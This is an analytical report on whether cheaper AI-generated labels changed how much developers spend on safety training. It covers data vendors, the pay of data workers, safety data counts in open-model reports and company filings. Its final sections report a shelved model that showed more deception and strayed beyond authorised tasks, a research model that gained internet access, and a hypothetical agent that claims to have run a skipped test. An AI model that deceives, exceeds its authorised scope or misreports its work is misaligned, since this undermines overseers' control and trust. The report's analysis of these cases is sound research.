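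In a guide advertising its own product, Mercor reports that its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16 to 27 per cent. The guide doesn't say that Alibaba bought anything from Mercor. Still, a gain of that size from fewer than 2,000 tasks would explain why developers pay so much for each one.

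Forbes also described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers. A developer that buys one avoids much of the design cost and some of the time needed to test training methods. Standardised safety datasets could bring the same savings, but the reported sales to Chinese labs are mainly of coding tasks and general labelling.

### Whether human data costs more than computing

Zhu and Kang added up the 2024 revenue of major data vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared it with the cost of computing for six models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. By their estimate, human data cost 3.1 times as much as computing. If that is right, even free computing would cut the combined bill by less than a quarter.

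The comparison is skewed towards this result. The computing figure covers only the final training run of each model, leaving out failed experiments, earlier research and the building of data centres. The data figure covers everything the vendors sold, to any customer and for any purpose, including experiments that never led to a released model. For example, it includes Google's payments to Scale, although the computing figure includes no Google models. Scale and Surge had combined sales of about $1.9 billion, so the ratio implies computing costs of only around $600 million for all six models.

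Zhu and Kang also estimate that the cost of human data grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while the cost of computing grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure is probably an average of individual companies' growth rates, since Zhu and Kang say it is largely due to Mercor's growth from a very small base. It can't be the growth in total spending, because Scale and Surge would then have earned about $20 million between them in 2023, which is hard to believe when investors valued Scale at nearly $14 billion the following year.

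Two case studies avoid some of these problems by looking at single models. Reinforcement learning for the Chinese model MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 samples and $500,000 of computing. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, Zhu and Kang estimate $60,000 for 600 samples and $360 for computing, a ratio of 167. They note that data would still cost more than computing in both cases at $10 per sample.

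Zhu and Kang's estimate, however, depends heavily on the price per sample. At the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues use for a human comparison, MiniMax's samples would have cost $182,000, about a third of the computing bill. At a cent each, they would have cost $1,400. MiniMax may not have paid people for most of them anyway, and Zhu and Kang say their estimate doesn't apply to samples copied from another model's output. Their conclusion is plausible for tasks that only experts can write, but it doesn't hold for ordinary preference data.

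The ratio may have changed since 2024. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis describes labs as "laser focused" on using more computing for reinforcement learning, which would lower the ratio, but expert tasks have also become a bigger business, which would raise it. Kang told The Verge that if AI labs were right about how well their models generalise, they would need less human data as performance improved, but so far they have bought more. He expects human data in each field to become the main bottleneck. OpenAI forecast lower spending on training data, which suggests that at least one large buyer disagreed.

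### Cuts at Scale AI

In early December 2026, Scale laid off dozens of people from its frontier data team, which helps refine models for labs such as OpenAI and Google. Business Insider first reported the cuts, and Faisal quotes Scale confirming that it was restructuring the team "to better serve the evolving needs" of its customers. Faisal links the cuts to labs doing more of their data work themselves and wanting more specialised evaluation.

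Scale's job cuts may reflect the company's own troubles rather than AI labels replacing human ones. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale and hired its chief executive, and rival labs paused their work with the company because they no longer trusted it to be neutral. A month later, Scale cut 200 employees, about 14 per cent of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Bloomberg report, the interim chief executive blamed hiring too many people too quickly. Scale has since turned towards large companies and government agencies, and *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) presents his appointment as part of that change. Demand at Handshake, a competitor, tripled after the Meta deal, so much of the business that Scale lost probably went to other annotation companies.

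Vendors are vulnerable even without such a scandal. Appen, an Australian company that once dominated the industry, got 80 per cent of its revenue from five technology companies. Its market value fell from $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million in late 2025, as customers left and training methods changed. Mercor got about 91 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from makers of foundation models, so it could decline as sharply if a few of them changed their methods.

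Buyers have also become more demanding. Huxiu reports that Chinese labs now calculate the return on their data purchases by comparing models trained with and without a dataset, and blacklist vendors whose data is poor. It also mentions reports of vendors paying experts to put their names to synthetic data. If this is common, some of the apparent revenue from human data comes from selling text written by models.

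### Who does the work

Ordinary raters have gained little from the boom in expert data. In 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, gives a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

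About two-thirds also waited at least three hours a week for tasks to appear, and 26 per cent waited more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for time without tasks. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight unpaid earns less than $12 for each hour at the computer.

The organisations behind the survey campaign for better conditions, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Even with a random sample of 160, the two-thirds figure would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The findings on training and deadlines are the most relevant to data quality. Among the respondents, 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. Some of the noise in human labels may therefore come from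 how vendors manage the work, and a developer that paid for more time and training might get better labels from the same people.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for experts such as programmers, lawyers and investment bankers, while Surge pays around $30 an hour on its general platform. Advertised rates can be misleading, though. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform that advertised $50 an hour for mathematicians to write difficult questions. Half of the tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid only $25 an hour, and the platform paid nothing for a question that the model answered too easily.

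High hourly rates also don't guarantee a full-time income. Mercor's $4 million a day, divided among its 30,000 contractors, comes to about $133 each. That is less than an hour's work a day at $150 an hour, or less than three hours at $50.

Projects can end without warning. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by Josh Dzieza of The Verge, describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI and later joined a Mercor project where several hundred people were writing sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the deposit on a flat. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. A screenwriter quoted by Longreads called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme".

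This system lets a developer cut its spending on people almost immediately. If an AI judge becomes good enough for a certain type of label, the developer can stop ordering that label from people without dismissing anyone. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, contractors at Scale described lower pay and less work. Like the later layoffs, these changes could be due to the Meta deal as much as to automation.

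### People who label violent and abusive material

To train a model or a filter to recognise abuse, someone has to read examples of it. OpenAI faced criticism for making ChatGPT less toxic with labelling outsourced to Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour (Fortune, 2024). The American survey found little mental health support for workers who deal with harmful content. In January 2025, contractors sued Scale, alleging that work with disturbing prompts had harmed them psychologically. Other lawsuits against Scale and Surge concern unpaid wages and whether the workers should count as employees.

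Harm to workers gives developers a reason to automate safety labels early. People who label descriptions of child abuse can end up needing counselling, quitting or suing, and using an AI judge avoids this. Constitutional AI is partly consistent with this incentive, since it replaced human labels for harmlessness but kept them for helpfulness.

But there are other explanations for that order. Refusals are easy to define with written rules, and human safety labels go out of date when the policy changes. The wages in Kenya also make cost an unlikely motive for automating that work. At $2 an hour, a worker who labels one passage a minute earns about 3 cents per label. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair of summaries with GPT-4 cost 6 cents. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the vendor's fee and the tasks differ, but the most harmful labelling may have been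 some of the cheapest, in which case automating it would have saved relatively little.

Developers also avoid much of the cost of the harm. Vendors employ or contract the workers, often in countries where it is difficult to sue an American company, and many injured workers pay for their own treatment. A developer that considered only its invoices would have little reason to protect them. Bad publicity and lawsuits add to that reason, but it's hard to tell by how much. A better test would compare how quickly developers automated the labelling of abusive text and of harmless text that was equally easy to judge, but vendors' revenue figures combine the two.

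Automation is unlikely to end workers' exposure to disturbing material. Anthropic still used people for adversarial testing and safety evaluation of Claude Opus 5, and someone has to check an AI judge's decisions for mistakes. If the judge handles the clear cases, people could review fewer examples but a larger proportion of new or ambiguous ones, which may be among the most disturbing.

### Where safety disappears in the figures

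None of the revenue figures separates safety work from capability work. Vendors told The Verge that demand was highest in economically valuable fields where answers are easy to verify, led by software engineering and followed by finance and consulting. These purchases seem intended to make models more capable, and they probably account for most of the growth.

Even an itemised bill might not show how much a developer spends on safety. Suppose a developer buys a simulated office in which an agent has to clear out old files and loses points for deleting anything without permission. Training in it makes the agent both more useful and safer, so the developer could count the purchase as either capability or safety spending.

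Savings on safety labels can have paid for only a small part of the boom in expert data. Nearly all the money must have come from investors and customers. Suppose a large lab used to buy 10 million human comparisons a year at $1.30 each and now gets them from an AI judge for a cent each. It saves $12.9 million a year, a little over 1 per cent of the roughly $1 billion a year that ARI says each leading lab spends on annotation.

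For a safety team, though, $12.9 million is a lot of money. At $100 an hour, it would pay for 129,000 hours of work by biologists or security experts, or about 65 people working full-time for a year. The vendors' revenue would not visibly change whether a lab hired all of them or none.

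## What open-model reports disclose about safety training

Some developers of open-weight models publish detailed technical reports, and a few also release the training data, so anyone can count the safety examples. The available counts give no sign that cheaper judgments led to more safety data. The best comparison is between two models that the research institute Ai2 released a year apart. Both had about 110,000 safety examples for supervised fine-tuning, but the newer model's dataset was more than twice as large, so the share of safety examples fell from 11.8 to 5.1 per cent.

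### What developers have published since 2023

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) dates from when people made the preference judgments. Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons on helpfulness and safety and trained a separate reward model for each. About 90% of the safety reward model's data concerned safety, and the rest helpfulness. In one reinforcement learning experiment, Meta held helpfulness samples at about 900,000 and raised safety samples from zero to about 100,000. Unsafe answers became rarer, while average helpfulness held steady.

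Meta describes Llama 3 as also trained on human preferences about helpfulness and safety, according to *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025). *TuCo* (2025) notes that Meta was by then adding synthetic data. Ai2 went further with Tulu 3 and used models as judges. *Tulu 3* (2024) notes that most successful models come with little information about their post-training data, code or methods.

The table compares eight models or model families. Olmo 3 has two rows because its two main versions used different data. A dash means the table has no information, though the developer may have published some.

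| Model | Who judged preferences | Safety examples | Safety's share | Separate safety stage | Published safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | People | About 100,000 in an RLHF experiment | About 10% | Yes, with its own reward model | Truthfulness, toxicity, bias, adversarial prompts |
| Llama 3 (2024) | People | — | — | — | Unsafe answers, wrongful refusals |
| Tulu 3 (2024) | Models | 110,983 for fine-tuning | 11.8% | No | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, wrongful refusals |
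| gpt-oss (2025) | — | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | — | Dangerous capabilities, before and after malicious fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | Models, or nobody | 110,295 for fine-tuning; 26,671 pairs | 5.1%; 10.3% | No | A combined safety score |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | Nobody | 89,642 for fine-tuning; 11,881 pairs | 4.0%; 5.9% | No | A combined safety score |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | — | — | — | Safety data within fine-tuning | — |
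| K2-Horizon (2026) | Automatic verifiers, in reinforcement learning | — | — | None among five specialist runs | Safety in chat and as an agent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | — | — | — | Removal of cyberattack material | Hacking ability |

The table omits several leading Chinese model families, including DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen. Such models can also be hard to classify. *GLM-5* (2026), for example, gives an explicitly incomplete list of its training that includes reasoning, general and agentic reinforcement learning. Safety training could be part of the general category or left off the list.

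Llama 2 had a separate safety reward model, but the Olmo 3 recipe has none and treats safety as one category among many. K2-Horizon, a family of six fully open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, gives safety an even smaller place in training. Its developers, the K2 Team, used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of the largest model, then merged them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists the specialisms as search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention. None is safety, which the team checked at the end. However, abstention presumably means declining to answer when the model has no good answer, which is a form of honesty, so some of this training could count as safety training.

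The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) appeared in the same month as *K2-Horizon* and has a section on reinforcement learning for safety. Its safety chapter is about 40 pages long and covers biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, hacking, child safety and tests by outside firms. Both teams could use equally cheap AI judges, so the price of labels can't explain why they organised their safety work so differently.

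### How Ai2 built Olmo 3's safety data

Ai2 released the data from every stage of Olmo 3's training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main versions: Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Each went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally reinforcement learning.

The team didn't write new safety prompts for the fine-tuning stage. It reused three public collections from Tulu 3:

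- CoCoNot contains requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, such as questions based on a false assumption.
- WildGuardMix combines harmful and harmless prompts.
- WildJailbreak includes harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals, along with harmless ones that look similar.

For Think, the team had DeepSeek-R1 write a chain of reasoning and an answer to each safety prompt. Automatic filters then removed unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition and mentions of other AI developers. The team checked code by running it and checked instruction following with programs that tested each constraint. The main description of the filters includes no similar check that a safety answer was safe.

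*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that Nvidia added instructions around unsafe prompts to produce suitable refusals in several styles, then filtered the answers with a content-safety classifier. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia first sorted each request into a class that determined how the model should respond. The improvement came from a more explicit policy, which takes human thought to write but requires no preference labels.

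Ettinger and colleagues ran experiments to decide which training data to include. They started with 100,000 examples, added as many as 100,000 more from a single category, and trained a model on the result. In the experiments for Think, adding safety data raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 40.9. In the experiments for Instruct, it lowered the average on eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0, the worst result of any category they added. The score on a coding test fell from 23.2 to 14.0. Instruction-following data lowered the coding score almost as much but raised the average.

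Both sets of experiments used an older model, OLMo 2, and none of their benchmarks measured safety. They therefore show part of the safety tax, the lost capability, but not how much the data improved safety. The team still kept some safety data in both versions.

For the next stage of Think's training, Ettinger and colleagues needed preference pairs, which they produced without asking anyone to judge the answers. They gave each prompt to two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and always labelled the larger model's answer "chosen" and the smaller one's "rejected". This method, called delta learning, relies on the gap in quality between the two answers. Fine-tuning Olmo directly on the larger model's answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training it on the pairs instead raised the score to 72.9.

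For Instruct, the team combined pairs of this kind with others that GPT-4.1 had judged, and with longer conversations. It again made the rejected answers worse on purpose. Its first attempt to improve on OLMo 2's preference data had used better models and a better judge but brought no gain, probably because most candidate answers were good and the pairs contained too little contrast.

Delta learning eliminates the cost of judging answers, leaving only the cost of generating two of them. But its rule, which labels the larger model's answer as better, suits mathematics more than safety. A large model will nearly always solve an equation better than a tiny one. If asked for hacking advice, both might refuse, or the tiny model might refuse while the large one helps, in which case the rule would label the harmful answer as better. In outside tests reported in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety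 in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), unsafe answers from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models became more common at the DPO stage, although the tests don't show whether this rule was the cause.

### Calculating safety's share

For the fine-tuning of Think 7B, the team used 10,227 examples from CoCoNot, 38,315 from WildGuardMix and 41,100 from WildJailbreak. They add up to 89,642, which is 4.0 per cent of all 2,268,468 examples. The same calculation for the other stages gives:

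| Version and stage | Safety examples | All examples | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B, fine-tuning | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Think, preference pairs | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | No safety category | 104,869 | — |
| Instruct, fine-tuning | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, preference pairs | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | No safety category | 171,950 | — |

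A few safety prompts may have entered reinforcement learning anyway, because some of the general chat prompts came from Tulu 3's fine-tuning data.

Ai2's own safety score, where higher is safer, doesn't track these shares. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 92.1 after fine-tuning and 88.9 after DPO, the stage where safety's share was highest. Think 7B improved from 67.7 to 70.7 during reinforcement learning, which had no safety category. Other data evidently affects how safely a model behaves, so a stage with more safety examples doesn't necessarily make the model safer.

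### Why a share of examples isn't a share of cost

The 4.0 per cent safety share for Think counts repeated prompts separately. Ai2 used many of the mathematics, science and coding prompts up to 16 times, each time with a different answer. If every prompt in those collections appeared 16 times, safety would make up about 9 per cent of the distinct prompts.

The computing needed for fine-tuning depends on the amount of text, and safety's share would probably be smaller if measured by text instead of by examples. Mathematical reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, while a refusal can be short. If safety examples averaged 1,000 tokens and all the others 10,000, safety's 4 per cent of the examples would make up only about 0.4 per cent of the text.

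Reinforcement learning further reduces the share of computing used for safety training. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, generating answers during this stage took about five times as much computing as learning from them. Almost all of this computing was used for mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

Staff effort is harder to estimate. Ai2 was able to take its safety prompts from existing collections, so the costs of Olmo 3 don't include the work of designing them. A company could use the same 89,642 examples but put many times as much work into safety by writing its own policies and having experts test them.

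Preference labels cost little compared with computing. Training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which Ettinger and colleagues value at $2.75 million. Having people judge all 11,881 safety pairs would have cost about $15,400, or 0.6 per cent of that sum, at the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues used. An AI judge at a cent per pair would have cost $119. Having people judge all 200,000 pairs would have cost $260,000, or more than 9 per cent of the computing bill. Cheap preference data therefore saved this project far more on capability than on safety.

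### Whether safety data grew

Moving from human to synthetic judgments doesn't seem to have increased safety's share of the data. Safety examples made up about 10 per cent of the data in Meta's Llama 2 experiment, and 5.9 and 10.3 per cent of the preference pairs for the two versions of Olmo 3. Their number fell from about 100,000 in the Llama 2 experiment to 11,881 and 26,671 for the Olmo 3 versions. But the comparison is imperfect because Meta was a far larger organisation than Olmo's developer and used RLHF instead of DPO, and its experiment may not reflect the final mix for Llama 2.

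The two Ai2 projects allow a better comparison because the same institute built both and reused its prompts:

| | Tulu 3 (2024) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples for fine-tuning | 110,983 | 110,295 |
| All examples for fine-tuning | 939,344 | 2,152,112 |
| Safety's share | 11.8% | 5.1% |

Olmo 3 had 1.2 million more examples than Tulu 3. Ai2 used the increase to make the model more capable, and none of it was for safety. Three collections that Tulu 3 didn't have, on logic puzzles, verifiable reasoning and the use of software tools, account for 698,000 of the added examples, or 58 per cent.

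This comparison is complicated because Ai2 built Olmo 3 Instruct on top of the fine-tuned Think model, which had already been trained on 89,642 safety answers. Counting both rounds, Instruct was trained on about 200,000 safety answers, nearly twice as many as Tulu 3. But these were mostly different answers to the same prompts, and safety answers still made up only 4.5 per cent of the combined data.

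Both projects also used AI judges, so the comparison can't show what happened when models replaced people. It does show how one developer behaved as synthetic data became cheaper and more plentiful. That developer, Ai2, resembled the single lab with a fixed safety target, though it may also have judged its existing safety data good enough. The final Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scored 87.6 for safety, slightly below OLMo 2 7B at 91.1 but well above Qwen 3 8B at 78.4.

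A technical limit may have mattered more than price or motive. Ettinger and colleagues found that more preference data didn't always help. On two of three example benchmarks, scores rose until the model had trained on roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. The team therefore treated the size of the dataset as a setting to tune, fixed a total, and experimented with the proportions of data within it.

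When the total number of preference pairs is fixed, each additional safety pair replaces one about coding, chat or something else. The developer gives up the capability the replaced pair would have added, whatever the price of labels. A developer that already has the most useful number of pairs might not add any when the price falls, unlike the cost-minimising lab in the single-lab formula. Its price elasticity would then be close to zero.

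Cheap synthetic preference data can also leave out safety almost entirely. *TuCo* gives the example of Zephyr-Gemma, a model fine-tuned on synthetic chat and preference data. The ratings took honesty into account, but the samples focused on helpfulness rather than on avoiding harm. A small team might not have been able to afford human labels for such a model, in which case cheap data led to another model with little safety training.

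### What the reports may hide

A developer can increase its safety work without reporting it. Technical reports mostly describe the data used to train the final model. They seldom give staff time, spending on outside experts, or the number of failed attempts. Even the Olmo 3 report, which is unusually complete, doesn't list the cost of safety work separately.

Some of the differences between developers also come from what they choose to disclose. The fullest data releases in the table come from Ai2, a non-profit institute, and from a university. Unlike commercial labs, neither depends on selling access to its models. They may feel less pressure to cut safety work, but they have less money for it, so their shares are a poor guide to what a large company does.

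A company can release a powerful open-weight model without publishing a technical report. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro with a launch post instead (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company might withhold its safety data to protect trade secrets, to avoid helping attackers, or because it has little to show, and outsiders can't tell which from the lack of disclosure alone.

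Changes in training methods make the counts harder to compare over time. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on Moonshot's technical report, describes how Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, was trained. Supervised fine-tuning was followed by reinforcement learning for a set of specialist models, and a single final model then learned from those specialists. In a process like this, much of the safety behaviour could pass from one model to another without appearing in a table as safety examples.

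### Safety learned from another model

Models can also inherit safety behaviour from a different developer's model. When DeepSeek-R1 writes the answers to Olmo 3's safety prompts, Olmo learns whatever DeepSeek taught R1 about refusing. DeepSeek had already paid for that training, so Ai2 paid only to generate the answers. Ordinary mathematics or chat examples could also pass on some of the teacher model's habits. Ettinger and colleagues evidently expected this, since they used a filter to detect Chinese political values in the reasoning.

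A model trained on a teacher model's answers can inherit the teacher's safety behavior, which can make a small safety dataset look more effective than it is. The model might refuse dangerous requests mainly because its teacher did, and a developer using a teacher with weaker safety training would get worse results from the same number of examples. Inheritance also makes the number of safety examples a less reliable measure of a developer's effort, because answers from a well-trained teacher depend on training that someone else already did.

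The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain few examples of such help. That might explain why K3 did much worse on hacking tests than its general ability suggested. If so, Anthropic's safety measures also made Moonshot's model less dangerous. But the accusation is unproven, and K3 could have been weak at hacking because Moonshot had concentrated on other skills.

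### Removing dangerous data instead of adding labels

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3 with much more computing for post-training, including reinforcement learning across what its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as hundreds of domains. On a hacking test where K3 had scored 33 per cent, the new model scored 90.5 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot then removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the score to 81 per cent. Moonshot released the weights only after this change.

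The removal undid about a sixth of the increase in the score. Writing an exploit takes many of the same skills as finding and fixing a bug, so a model that gets better at programming will probably get better at hacking even if it never trains on examples of attacks. Moonshot could perhaps have lowered the score further by removing more coding data, but that would also have weakened the programming ability that most of its customers want.

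For this, Moonshot needed a way to recognise cyberattack material, a test of hacking ability, and the willingness to release a model that scored lower than it could have. The lost ability is also a drawback, since security teams use the same skills to test their own systems. None of this work required anyone to compare two answers, so cheaper preference labels would do little to change what it requires or to reduce the drawback.

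For open-weight models, removing data from the training set is usually harder to undo than training the model to refuse. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, and OpenAI showed that attackers could switch off some of the safety behaviour of gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Restoring the missing knowledge requires finding suitable data and training the model on it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI also filtered harmful material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. It reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, which must have reduced the cost. OpenAI then fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that even this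 version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability, and that existing open models came close to matching it on most of the biology tests.

This kind of attack requires a strong training team, a lot of compute and experts who can judge the results. It may well have cost more than all the preference labels in Olmo 3, but it doesn't increase the number of safety examples. A developer could therefore do more for safety by moving money from refusal labels to filtering and adversarial testing, even if it ended up with less safety data.

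## What company accounts and rules show about safety effort

Company accounts include costs that technical reports leave out, such as salaries and failed experiments. They suggest that the largest developers could easily afford human safety labels even before cheap AI labels were available. Ten million human comparisons at $1.30 each would have cost Anthropic $13 million, about 0.3 per cent of its 2025 spending on research computing. Delays can cost far more than labels. OpenAI shelved one model and paused training twice in 2026, and label prices probably had little to do with any of these decisions.

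### Labels as a share of research budgets

Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research and development, computing for customers, staff, and everything else. There is no category for safety or training data. The Chinese figures come from documents that both companies published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

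Payments to annotation vendors probably fall under "everything else", which Epoch AI couldn't separate from staff costs at Anthropic. The two categories together came to $2.9 billion in 2025. If Anthropic spent the roughly $1 billion a year on annotation that ARI attributes to each leading lab, annotation took about a third of the $2.9 billion. That share is possible but seems high, since the rest had to cover salaries, offices and marketing.

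Labels generated by AI would appear as computing costs instead. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) counts generating synthetic data as research computing, along with experiments and models that developers never release.

The final training runs of released models made up an estimated 9.6 per cent of research computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The error ranges are wide, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent without its video models. Zhu and Kang estimate that human data cost 3.1 times as much as final training runs. If those runs made up a tenth of research computing costs at every developer, human data would cost about 30 per cent as much as research computing.

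The table shows what three purchases of human data would cost as a share of a year's spending on research computing. The smallest matches the harmlessness dataset for Constitutional AI.

| Developer and period | Research computing | 183,000 comparisons at $1.30 | 10 million comparisons at $1.30 | 100,000 expert rubrics at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.005% | 0.26% | 2% |
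| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 0.006% | 0.32% | 2.4% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 0.11% | 6% | 46% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 0.17% | 9% | 71% |

The MiniMax figure may be too low, since Epoch AI's own breakdown shows the company spent $142 million in only nine months. A higher figure would reduce the labels' share.

The price of simple labels can't have limited safety training much at OpenAI and Anthropic in these years. Getting a dataset like the one for Constitutional AI for free would hardly have changed the rest of their budgets. MiniMax could have afforded that dataset too. Ten million human comparisons would have cost it more than a quarter of what it spent on staff over nine months, while AI labels at a cent each would have cut the bill to $100,000. But the expert rubrics would still be very expensive for a developer of that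 size, because AI judges don't write them.

Label prices probably mattered more when developers first adopted AI feedback. Anthropic's revenue in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, was $41 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Ten million human comparisons would have cost almost a third of that.

### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and has since amended the filing several times. Its costs have grown so quickly that labels are now an even smaller share of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure costs in the first half of the year were nearly four times as high as a year earlier. Most of that money went to research and development, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows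 most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts total operating expenses for that quarter at $17.5 billion. At that rate, Anthropic spends enough to buy ten million human comparisons every hour and 40 minutes.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists $2 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme and $5 billion for computing that Anthropic rented at short notice. The published figures don't list safety training, safety research or preference data separately. A safety researcher's salary is counted under pay and their experiments under computing, so the totals don't show whether safety's share of spending rose or fell as preference labels became cheaper.

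OpenAI's accounts are public only through press reports. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. OpenAI reportedly expected to spend $500 million on training data in 2026, which would be about 1.5 per cent of its 2025 costs, but that figure covers every kind of data, not just preference data. Google's spending on AI models is harder to isolate because the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet, also cover search, advertising and cloud services.

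Anthropic gives investors more detail about the trade-offs it faces. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company warns capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Cheap labels could help develop these measures, but they are less useful for showing that the measures work. Anthropic also warns that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they increasingly carry out its safety research and have become better at getting around some safety techniques. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists this among the filing's most striking risks. If Anthropic became less able to measure alignment, an AI judge's blind spots would also be harder to find.

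*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that 5 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. That is more than a hundred times the cost of ten million human comparisons. Much of this revenue may have come from rivals who used Claude's answers to train their own models, rather than from dangerous uses. Enforcing its rules strictly could still cost Anthropic far more revenue than it could save on labels.

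Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Mowshowitz also concludes that the company will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to reassure investors about costs, so Anthropic could be more willing to pay than the filing suggests.

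### OpenAI's shelved model and training pauses

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

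Better preference data might have prevented this delay, since training can reward honesty and respect for limits. But the judge has to recognise deceptive answers. If a coding agent claims to have run a test that it skipped, a judge who sees only the agent's summary may prefer that claim to an honest admission, and training on a million such labels would teach the model to lie. To catch the lie, someone has to give the judge the full record of the agent's actions and check that the judge reads it correctly. OpenAI could already afford as many simple labels as it wanted, so a lower price alone would probably not have prevented GPT-6.1 Astra's delay.

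The two pauses had even less to do with labels, since cheap labels don't help while the training that would use them is on hold. Axios reported the first, a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. These measures require engineers and computing but no preference data.

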